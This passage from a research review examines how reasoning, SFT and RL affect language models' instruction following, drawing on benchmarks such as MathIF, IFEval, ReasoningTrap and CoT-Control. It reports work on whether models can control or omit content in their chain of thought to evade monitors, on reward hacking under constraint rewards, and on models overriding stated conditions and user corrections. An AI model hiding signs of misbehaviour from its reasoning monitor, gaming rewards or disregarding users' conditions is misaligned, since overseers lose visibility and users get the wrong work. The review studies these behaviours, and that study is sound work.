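Of the 23 models, 21 also solved fewer mathematics problems when the prompt included constraints. Few responses were both correct and fully compliant, and Fu and colleagues argue from this that models often sacrifice one for the other. Their counts don't support this. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.1% of the problems and followed all the constraints in 27.9%. If the two were unrelated, it would do both in about 9.0% of cases, and it did both in 8.8%. The three other models with published counts did both slightly more often than this calculation predicts. Easy problems may make both more likely, which could hide a trade-off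 in the overall counts.

Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics to test the effects of SFT and RL. SFT used about 18,000 correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and RL used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives strict MathIF scores.

| Starting model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 7.86% | 7.86% | 9.52% | 10.95% |
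| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 7.86% | 7.62% | 10.48% | 14.52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 7.86% | 7.14% | 8.33% | 7.62% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 8.09% | 8.57% | 7.85% | 7.86% |

Three of the models complied so rarely before training that their scores could not fall much. None fell by more than nine prompts, and drops that small could be due to chance. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 67 compliant responses to 33 after SFT. RL after SFT lowered the count by only one more, while RL without SFT lowered it by 23 from the original 67.

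A small extra reward for marking the reasoning as separate from the answer reduced the drop in instruction following after RL from 23 prompts to six. Part of the drop may therefore come from models failing to separate the two clearly. For example, a rule against commas is much harder to follow if several paragraphs of reasoning count as part of the answer.

### Longer reasoning and forgotten constraints

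In MathIF, responses with longer reasoning followed the constraints less often. Harder problems could explain this, since they take more reasoning and may also make the constraints harder to follow, so Fu and colleagues changed the length directly. When a small model distilled from R1 was about to stop reasoning, they added "Wait" to make it continue. Its soft score on school mathematics fell steadily as the number of extensions rose from two to eight.

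They also continued the same model's training with RL under four limits on response length:

| Training | Strict MathIF score | Average mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before further RL | 17.14% | 36.13% |
| RL, limit of 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 28.73% |
| RL, limit of 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.32% |
| RL, limit of 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 40.03% |
| RL, limit of 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 39.82% |

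Compliance rose slightly under the tightest limit and fell under the loosest, which suggests that the effect of RL depends on how much reasoning it encourages. However, the largest change from the starting score was 12 prompts, and Fu and colleagues report only one run per limit.

Models may fail to follow a constraint because a long stretch of reasoning separates it from the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, a gain of 65 prompts. The model was evidently able to comply in many of the cases it had failed. However, its accuracy fell from 70.00% to 63.81%, and the remedy did not work for every model. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B gained about one point of compliance and lost almost 22 points of accuracy.

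### Compliance when a model reasons first

Reasoning can make models worse at following instructions even without additional training. Li and colleagues tested over 20 models on IFEval and ComplexBench, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and found that reasoning consistently lowered their scores. In an earlier version of the study, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when told to reason, and all did worse on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had one of the largest drops on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

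Many of these were ordinary models prompted to reason, so RL for reasoning cannot explain their losses. The gaps were much smaller for models whose developers had trained them to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% with thinking off and 90.2% with it on, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and its reasoning counterpart, R1, 83.3%.

Li and colleagues read through the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning often helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and forgot a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. For example, a model might add an English translation to a response that was supposed to contain no English.

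To explain the failures, they measured constraint attention. When a language model writes a token, it draws on earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. They then calculated the average weight on those words while the model wrote its answer:

drop in constraint attention = average weight without reasoning − average weight with reasoning

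This drop occurred in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average drop was larger where reasoning had worsened compliance than where reasoning had improved compliance.

A positive drop is weak evidence by itself, because adding text reduces attention to everything before it. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would receive 0.5%. After another 800 tokens of reasoning, each would receive 0.1%, whether or not it was part of a constraint. The difference between helpful and harmful cases is more informative, but still a correlation. Researchers could test the explanation by increasing attention to the constraints and checking whether compliance improves.

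Unlike Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and compliance. The two results may apply to different ranges of length. An ordinary model usually gives a short explanation when prompted to reason step by step, whereas MathIF allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens.

Li and colleagues tried four remedies: putting examples with corrected reasoning in the prompt, having the model review and revise its answer, letting the model decide whether to reason, and having a separate classifier make that decision. The table gives IFEval scores for four of the models.

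| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Examples | Review | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 80.2% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

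The classifier was the most consistent remedy across the two benchmarks, but each model needed its own, trained on half of the benchmark's prompts. It might do worse on unfamiliar instructions. For most models on IFEval, it did no better than turning reasoning off. Reviewing the answer worked well on IFEval but lowered ComplexBench scores for 10 of 14 models.

Switching a model's thinking mode on and off gives a cleaner comparison. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval in both modes on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Thinking lowered the Qwen3 scores by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, while three Hunyuan scores rose by 1.48 to 3.33 points and the fourth did not change. Results on individual prompts changed more than these averages suggest. Between 10% and 24% of prompts went from pass to fail or the reverse, although some might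 also have changed after a trivial rewording of the prompt.

Thinking improved compliance with constraints that require planning across a whole answer and reduced compliance with constraints on exact form, which a single stray character can break. Senthil Kumar defined these two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in Qwen3 partly reflects how the groups were chosen. The four Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all had the same pattern, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 points on exact form. In Qwen3, the loss on exact form was 8.5 points overall but about 2 points when comparing answers of similar length, so longer answers may account for much of the loss.

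### SFT and RL on the same mathematics problems

Comparing a model with its reasoning switched on and off does not test the effect of training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared over 20 reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Those trained with RL largely kept their general abilities, while those trained only with SFT often lost some. This is indirect evidence about instruction following, because IFEval, which tests it, was only one of four benchmarks in the paper's group of tasks that need little reasoning.

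In a more direct, controlled experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base in three ways on the same mathematics problems. Two SFT runs used correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, generated with thinking mode on for one run and off for the other. The third run used RL with GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3-14B-Base | Average on mathematics | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 69.2% |
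| SFT, solutions with thinking | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| SFT, solutions without thinking | 32.3% | 41.4% |
| RL | 53.8% | 70.0% |

SFT lowered the model's IFEval score by about 27 points, while RL did not lower it. The drop was just as large when the SFT examples contained no thinking, so training on long reasoning was not necessary to cause it. Huan and colleagues also found that SFT changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than RL did, including on tasks unrelated to mathematics. This is unsurprising because only SFT trained the model on another model's text.

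Two experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also found little or no loss from RL. After the tool training described in the section on invented tools, Yin and colleagues measured a drop from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 60.8% to 59.4% on ComplexBench. They ran these tests to check whether a general loss of instruction following could explain the much larger rise in invented tools, and concluded that it could not.

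In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with RL on mathematics alone. Before training, the model scored 72.82% on IFEval when it answered directly and 69.50% when it reasoned first. After training, its score when reasoning first rose to 72.08%, which recovered most of the loss.

Some developers have had worse results. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models trained to work on software, warns that RL tends to make models forget rules in the system prompt unless training explicitly covers them. In over half of the tasks, the model earned no reward because it broke such a rule before its code was evaluated. To fix this, the developers added synthetic system prompts to the training tasks. The warning comes from practical experience with agents, where rules may restrict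 which tools a model can use. IFEval doesn't test whether models follow such restrictions.

An average score can also rise while a model loses the ability to follow some instructions. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each prompt before and after RL on mathematics. For Qwen3-8B-Base on IFEval, the average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 9.8 points. The model had become more consistent, with more prompts on which its attempts either all succeeded or all failed, and both groups grew. A second model and a second benchmark showed the same pattern.

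This matters for persistence because asking again is one of the simplest responses when a model ignores an instruction. After this training, the first attempt would succeed more often, but repeated attempts would help on fewer prompts.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Starting model | Training | Test | Compliance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT on mathematics | MathIF | 15.95% → 7.86% |
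| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | MathIF | 15.95% → 10.48% |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on mathematics | IFEval | 69.2% → 42.3% |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | RL on mathematics | IFEval | 69.2% → 70.0% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on tool tasks | IFEval | 62.4% → 59.8% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | IFEval | 69.5% → 72.1% |

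In both studies that tried the two methods, SFT on another model's mathematics solutions harmed instruction following more than RL did. Only one of the studies found that RL did any harm. The starting model may matter, but whether it was a base or instruction-tuned model does not alone explain the results, since RL left IFEval scores almost unchanged in both kinds.

The choice of test is a more likely explanation. MathIF measures whether a model follows instructions while doing mathematics, the activity that RL trained. A model that has learned one way of writing out mathematics may be less able to do so without commas or in 200 words, yet still follow the same rules in a letter or a recipe. IFEval would not detect such a change. Running MathIF on Huan and colleagues' RL-trained model would test this explanation.

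The length and format of the reasoning probably also contribute, given the results with response limits and the format reward. Many reasoning models have been through both SFT and RL, and some, such as R1's distilled models, had no RL of their own. A loss of instruction following in a released model is therefore not good evidence that RL in particular caused it.

### Rewarding compliance directly

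RL can reward a model for following any constraint that a program can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a version of Tulu 3 8B this way after it had been through SFT and DPO. They wrote 29 new kinds of constraint for training and another 58 for a test called IFBench, so that the model could not do well by only memorising familiar constraints.

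| Benchmark | Before | After RL on constraints |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred answers) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The model kept nearly all of its mathematical ability, but its answers became much less appealing. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to prioritise the constraint over the recipe. The researchers suggest adding a reward model trained on preferences to balance the two.

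*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) found that RL on constraints had also raised compliance and lowered response quality in publicly released checkpoints. The paper's method, CALIF, adds a bonus based on the likelihood of the response. With it, models improved on IFBench while response quality stayed near or above its original level.

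Rewarding compliance can also create an artifact in which the model follows an instruction literally but neglects the rest of the request. IFEval scores do not reveal this because the benchmark checks only whether the response meets the constraints.

When training models that already reason, Ren and colleagues combined constraint training with mathematics and science questions. The IFEval score of a 7B model distilled from R1 rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, and its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%. Its scores on two sets of competition problems fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.9% and from 38.7% to 36.0%. The model kept most of its reasoning ability, perhaps because the training continued to reward it.

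When Wei and colleagues trained base models to follow constraints without including mathematics in the training, the models became clearly worse at mathematics. As training progressed, they increasingly answered mathematics problems without working through them, and they solved fewer competition problems at least once in repeated attempts. The first token of the response changed most, and experiments that controlled the opening showed that it affected success. The decline probably came more from how the models began their answers than from forgotten mathematics.

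This also limited how much they could learn afterwards, since GRPO learns only from problems that a model solves in some attempts and fails in others. When Wei and colleagues followed the constraint training with RL on mathematics, the share of problems with mixed results fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. The model still failed about half of the problems in every attempt.

Training on instruction following does not always weaken reasoning. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used RL to train a model to follow instructions, with a language model scoring its responses against a checklist. The training included no mathematics problems, but it also raised mathematics scores, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and 3.7 to 4.3 points on a competition set. One difference from the work of Wei and colleagues is that the starting model, Command R7B, was not a base model.

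Training on mathematics can also improve instruction following. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about complex instructions. Its average on seven instruction-following benchmarks fell from 68.3% to 64.8% when they trained it on instructions alone, but rose from 68.3% to 73.4% when they included an equal share of mathematics problems. The same training failed with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which produced endless meaningless reasoning and fell from 77.6% to 13.5% on IFEval.

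### Frontier models in 2026

IFEval no longer separates the strongest models well. By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. IFBench was harder, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on it at that time, but that result is too old to describe the current leading models. High scores on either test warrant some caution, because Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models can get full marks for responses with little substance.

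*Harness-IF* (2026) is a more relevant test for persistent habits. It covers 12 frontier models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks and scores 256 rules individually, separating those that go against a model's usual behaviour from the rest. Every model did worse on the rules that opposed its habits. Some of these rules may be harder to follow for other reasons, but the result suggests that an overall compliance score will overstate how well an instruction can suppress an established habit.

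Models also followed rules in system prompts, project files and user messages more reliably than rules in tool and skill descriptions. If a model habitually misuses a tool, a correction in the system prompt may therefore work better than one in the tool's description.

### Instructions about the reasoning text

A user may also want to control the reasoning itself, for example by asking for it in Spanish or setting a word limit. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions with such instructions. The models complied in 15.6% of cases on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the answer. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B complied in 78.7% of cases in its answers but only 25.0% in its reasoning.

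Compliance varied greatly with the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but none of the six models ever wrote its reasoning in JSON or entirely in capitals. SFT on examples of compliant reasoning helped somewhat, raising GPT-OSS-20B's score from 11% to 27%.

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduces a set of tests called CoT-Control. In one, the model has to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions like this only 5% of the time. Larger models controlled their reasoning text better, but control fell with more RL, longer reasoning and harder problems.

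The decline with more RL is some of the most direct evidence that RL itself can weaken instruction following. It is consistent with grading only the final answer, which doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning. The CoT-Control paper, however, describes the mechanism as not well understood.

One partial explanation is that models tend to begin their reasoning with the same words. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 almost always begin with "Okay", which immediately breaks an instruction to write only in capitals. The instruction makes a compliant opening more likely, but not nearly enough to replace the usual one. GLM-5.2, whose openings vary more, complied about half the time. These are all released models, so the results cannot show whether RL made the openings so rigid.

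The CoT-Control researchers regard this failure as useful. Developers increasingly look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's reasoning text, and a model that could control what it writes there could leave those signs out. Control stayed low even when the tests gave models an incentive to evade a monitor, and optimising the prompts to increase it did not help much. Models that knew they were being monitored had slightly more control. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, but because larger models have more control, they recommend that developers keep measuring it in future models.

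A user who asked for reasoning in Spanish does not want English, but a developer who relies on monitoring may prefer that the model cannot adjust its reasoning on request. It is therefore unclear whether low control over reasoning meets the first section's definition of an artifact.

A model's ability to leave things out of its reasoning seems more worrying than other kinds of control. Across 12 models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that those better at adding something to their reasoning, or changing its style, were mostly easier to monitor. The ability to leave things out sometimes went with worse monitoring, and models that were good at it tended to be worse at the other kinds. Twelve models are too few to settle the matter, but a single score for control can hide how good a model is at leaving things out. The "chromosome" test measures this ability, though leaving out one word is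 much easier than leaving out every sign of a plan.

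## Problem conditions and corrections that models override

Some instructions, such as a ban on commas, change only the form of an answer, but others are part of the problem itself. A model that overrides one of these others can reason without error and still solve the wrong problem. Models also sometimes keep to their first approach after a user corrects the problem or points out a mistake. There is good evidence that models do both, but much less on whether RL is responsible.

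### The altered problems in ReasoningTrap

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes "reasoning rigidity", in which a model understands a problem's conditions but overrides them in favour of a familiar solution. Its test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. For the mathematics set, GPT-4o-mini generated five unusual variants of each of 220 existing problems from the American competition AIME and the hardest level of MATH500. Another model and a human reviewer then removed variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too similar to the original, leaving 34 based on AIME and 50 based on MATH500.

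The puzzles are variations on ten classics, simplified until the answer is almost obvious. In one, a gardener has to measure three gallons of water and has a three-gallon jug.

Another example alters Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the original, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model answering without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

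### Measuring the pull of the familiar solution

To measure how closely a model's reasoning follows the original solution, Jang and colleagues split it into paragraphs. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts are similar, to compare each paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Then:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

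If 8 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 40%. Accuracy changed little up to about 40% and fell sharply above it, so a model can apparently consider the familiar solution and still recover. In reasoning models, wrong attempts became more contaminated as they went on. This does not show that contamination causes the errors, because a model that is solving the original problem will write text that resembles the original solution.

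A second measure, p-pass@1, tries to separate rigidity from misunderstanding:

p-pass@1 = correct attempts that understood the conditions / all attempts that understood the conditions

If a model understands the conditions in 12 of 16 attempts and answers 6 of those 12 correctly, it scores 50%, regardless of the other four. GPT-4o-mini judges understanding by checking whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt contain steps similar to any in the reference solution.

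| Without → with reasoning | AIME variants, p-pass@1 | Puzzles, p-pass@1 | Puzzles, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 59.1% → 49.2% | 40.9% → 39.1% | 30.2% → 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 45.1% → 33.3% | 74.3% → 38.3% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 46.2% → 24.1% | 74.2% → 38.5% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.7% → 49.1% | 66.2% → 51.7% | 54.0% → 50.6% |
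| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 58.6% → 50.5% | 70.1% → 69.4% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 57.8% → 57.0% | 80.0% → 65.9% | 73.3% → 52.8% |

On the AIME variants, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 59.12 ± 7.81 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 49.21 ± 6.79. Jang and colleagues do not define these margins. If they are 95% margins and the scores are independent, the margin on the 9.9-point gap is √(7.81² + 6.79²), or about 10.3 points, so there may be no real difference. If they are standard errors, the evidence for a difference is even weaker. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, since both attempted the same 34 problems.

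The evidence is stronger when all the models are considered together. Jang and colleagues compared eight reasoning models or modes with their non-reasoning counterparts on three sets of problems. Reasoning lowered p-pass@1 in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest differences came from switching on Qwen3's thinking mode for the puzzles, and these were far outside the margins of error.

The check for understanding may exaggerate some gaps. The judge reads only the first 15 paragraphs, which can contain all of a short answer but only the beginning of a long piece of reasoning. When it reads a whole solution, it is more likely to pass the attempts that turned out well. QwQ-32B's result on the puzzles depends on this check, because it did better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct when all attempts counted. The general pattern holds without the check, since accuracy over all attempts was lower with reasoning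 in 22 of the 24 comparisons.

Some of the reference answers are also wrong. The paper's appendix prints six of the mathematics problems, and two have incorrect answers. One problem asks for every real x that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

The reference answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. The other problem uses each digit from 1 to 9 once, with a to f consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / ghi, where the letters are multiplied together. The reference answer is 1/36. A smaller value is possible:

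(1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84

In a third problem, the requested minimum does not exist. Such errors penalise careful work, so they could make reasoning models look more rigid than they are. They do not affect the puzzles, where the largest gaps appeared.

### Three patterns and the hints against them

Jang and colleagues found three recurring patterns in the contaminated reasoning:

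- **Interpretation overload:** the model considers several readings of a clear condition and drifts away from the plain one.
- **Input distrust:** the model assumes that the user made a typing or translation error. In one case, it treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a mistake, and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the conditions, usually the later or more noticeable ones.

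They wrote three hints based on these patterns and added them to Qwen3-32B's response. The hints stated that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model had to follow the instructions as written. On the AIME variants, p-pass@1 rose from 33.3% to between 38.2% and 45.3%, depending on the hint. On the MATH500 variants, it rose from 34.6% to between 37.8% and 46.9%. The smaller gains are well within the margins of error. With the best hint, the model scored about as well as it did on the AIME variants with thinking off, with little or no drop in its score on the original problems.

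Limiting the reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised the score more but made the model much worse at ordinary problems. Its p-pass@1 rose to 53.7% on the AIME variants but fell from 75.4% to 31.1% on the original AIME problems. Longer reasoning is not always harmful, however. When o4-mini used medium instead of low reasoning effort, its scores on both sets of mathematics variants rose by more than 10 points.

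### Memorised problems as an explanation

A model can fall back on a familiar solution only if it has learned one, and classic puzzles are common online. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested memorisation with 30 riddles and 30 near-copies that have no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the copy, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that three days have passed.

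In *The Riddle Riddle*, nine models, none using a thinking mode, answered 84.9% of real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of altered copies that should be read literally. The 100 human participants showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the copies correctly. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models did better on riddles they could recite and worse on the altered copies of those riddles. The nine models included some of the stronger ones of early 2026, and their results varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the copies literally, while each of the other models looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

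*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives models examples of the new rules. Qwen2.5 models, especially the smaller ones, often reverted to standard answers, and even the 32B model adapted only partly.

Memorisation can therefore produce the behaviour without extended reasoning, but it cannot explain all of ReasoningTrap's results. Qwen3-32B has the same weights, and so the same memorised puzzles, with thinking on or off, yet its accuracy on the puzzles was 67.7% with thinking off and 37.2% with it on. Written reasoning seems to give some models more opportunity to return to the memorised solution.

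The evidence about RL is weaker. Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with five models from the same family trained by different RL methods, and all five had lower p-pass@1 on the AIME variants. However, the comparison treated the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point, while at least one of the five, Open-Reasoner-Zero, was trained with RL on the base model and never received that instruction tuning. Open-Reasoner-Zero's overall accuracy was lower than the instruction-tuned model's on the AIME variants (43.0% against 51.5%) but slightly higher on the MATH500 variants. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which part of RL, if any, causes rigidity.

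Misprinted training problems are one way RL could teach a model to distrust its input. If the stored answer belongs to the intended problem, only attempts that "correct" the text get the reward. GRPO would then reinforce second-guessing the user, by the counting rule from the first section. Researchers could test this by training one model on clean problems and another on a set with deliberate misprints, then running both on ReasoningTrap.

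### Instructions to reason in a particular way

Users can also specify which kind of reasoning a model should use. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) told eight models to use deduction (drawing a conclusion that must follow from a rule), induction (inferring a rule from examples) or abduction (finding the most plausible explanation). Each question suited one of these methods, but the models received it with each of the three instructions in turn. GPT-5.1 classified the other models' reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash classified GPT-5.1's.

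In 43.5% of responses, the model ignored the instruction and used the method that suited the question. In 18.6%, it followed an unsuitable instruction, and in 5.7%, it neither followed the instruction nor used a suitable method. In the remaining 32.2%, it followed an instruction that suited the question.

These shares understate how often models override an instruction, because a third of the instructions matched the question. Among the two thirds that conflicted with it, models kept the suitable method in about 65% of cases (43.5 / 66.7) and complied in about 28%.

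The override can be hard to see. When asked to use abduction to judge whether Missoula is in Montana, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but then deduced the answer directly from a premise that listed Missoula among Montana's cities.

Models usually answered more accurately when they overrode the instruction. On a set of formal logic questions, they were generally 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate when they used the suitable method than when they complied with an unsuitable instruction. Some of the instructions may also have been impossible to follow usefully, since there is little to hypothesise about when a premise gives the answer. Overriding these instructions is therefore a less clear failure than treating infertile rabbits as fertile. Qwen models complied less with thinking on than off, but Tan and colleagues did not compare models before and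 after RL.

Probes identified the requested method from the models' activations almost perfectly, even when the models did not use it. Tan and colleagues conclude that models represent the instruction and then follow a competing tendency. But the study used only three instruction prompts, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting which one the model had received. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises a similar concern about probes for types of reasoning.

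Changing the activations is a more direct test. Tan and colleagues collected pairs of compliant and non-compliant responses and calculated

steering vector = average of (compliant activations − non-compliant activations)

They then added a multiple of this vector to four middle layers of Olmo 3 7B, the least compliant model, as it generated its response. Compliance rose by up to 29%, and larger multiples had larger effects. However, strong steering sometimes made the model fail to follow the rest of the task's instructions. On questions about everyday events, accuracy under the abduction instruction fell even though abduction was the right method, apparently because the model stopped marking its final answer as requested. Steering in the opposite direction improved accuracy and made the model more likely to answer without reasoning.

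### New information in the middle of reasoning

A condition can also change while the model is working. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) studies this using altered mathematics and programming problems, each paired with an update that restores the original. In one example, the model starts by looking for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 and a third side of prime length (the answer is 22). The update changes the equal sides to 8, allows any whole number for the third side and asks for the largest perimeter (31).

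Wu and colleagues recorded each model's full reasoning, cut it at points from 10% to 90% of its length, inserted an update to the problem and let the model continue. The system prompt had told the model to expect updates, but accuracy still fell by up to 60% when the update came late. At the 30% point, about 80% of the errors after updates involved what they call self-doubt, in which the model questions the update and continues with the old problem. GPT-OSS-20B rarely did this, while Qwen3-8B and Magistral Small did it more often.

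A short addition in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user, removed the loss on GSM8K and MATH500. The models were therefore able to use the new information on these problems. The addition helped less on AIME and programming, where Qwen3 remained especially fragile. A paraphrase worked about as well.

The suspicion is partly reasonable because the update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where a user cannot normally write, and a model that trusted any such text would be easy to manipulate. Placing the update in a new user message also worked better than the unguided version, though slightly less well than the added statement. Model size mattered only at the low end, where Qwen3-1.7B struggled even on easy problems. The 8B and 32B versions responded appropriately.

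Wu and colleagues also checked for memorisation by giving models the altered problems without any update. The models almost never gave the answers to the original problems, so they were not simply reciting familiar answers. ReasoningTrap's results differ, perhaps because its conditions make the usual method wrong, while most of Wu and colleagues' alterations change numbers and leave that method intact.

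Models can also overreact to an interruption. When told to answer faster, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes abandoned their reasoning within a few tokens, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. When the researchers forcibly ended the reasoning section, models often continued reasoning in the answer, sometimes making it ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared as code comments.

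### Feedback after a wrong answer

A model should find it easier to correct a finished answer, because it can start again. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at each question in nine datasets. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, with access to the correct answer, the full solution where one existed and all earlier attempts. A filter hid the correct answer from the model being tested.

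Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the estimated accuracy of a model that used all the feedback. The best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Detailed feedback still helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

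Jiang and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong. Depending on the question set and whether thinking was on, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. This category, "feedback resistance", includes both models that will not change their approach and those that cannot carry out the correction. For example, no model scored above 20% on five-digit multiplication with the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, and a likely reason is that the models were unable to apply those rules.

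Multiple-choice questions are better evidence of rigidity. MMLU has four options per question, so a model that never repeats a rejected option will find the right one within four attempts. Models often returned to the same one or two choices instead.

Neither a model's initial confidence nor the number of reasoning steps a problem required predicted whether the model would improve. The popularity of the people and things in a question, measured by Wikipedia page views, showed no consistent relationship with improvement. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of unusually hard questions cannot explain the result.

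Making the models' output more random helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The prompt for each new attempt included all the earlier wrong answers, which may have encouraged the model to repeat them, as with o3's invented program. The experiments did not isolate this possible cause, but giving the feedback without the previous attempts would show how much it matters.

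Neither study of corrections compares a model before and after RL. The closest comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and with thinking off. On three of the four question sets, feedback resistance accounted for nearly the same share of the remaining errors in both modes. On the fourth, GPQA, the share was lower with thinking on. These results don't suggest that reasoning makes feedback harder to use, but they provide little evidence about the effects of RL.

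### Training models to revise

Ordinary RL on mathematics gives a model little practice at accepting corrections. The problem stays fixed and nobody comments on the attempt, so there are no successful responses to user corrections for GRPO to reinforce. Wu and colleagues propose adding simulated interruptions to training, with penalties for self-doubt and for giving up too early. Jiang and colleagues suggest training on feedback with SFT or RL. Neither group has tried its proposal.

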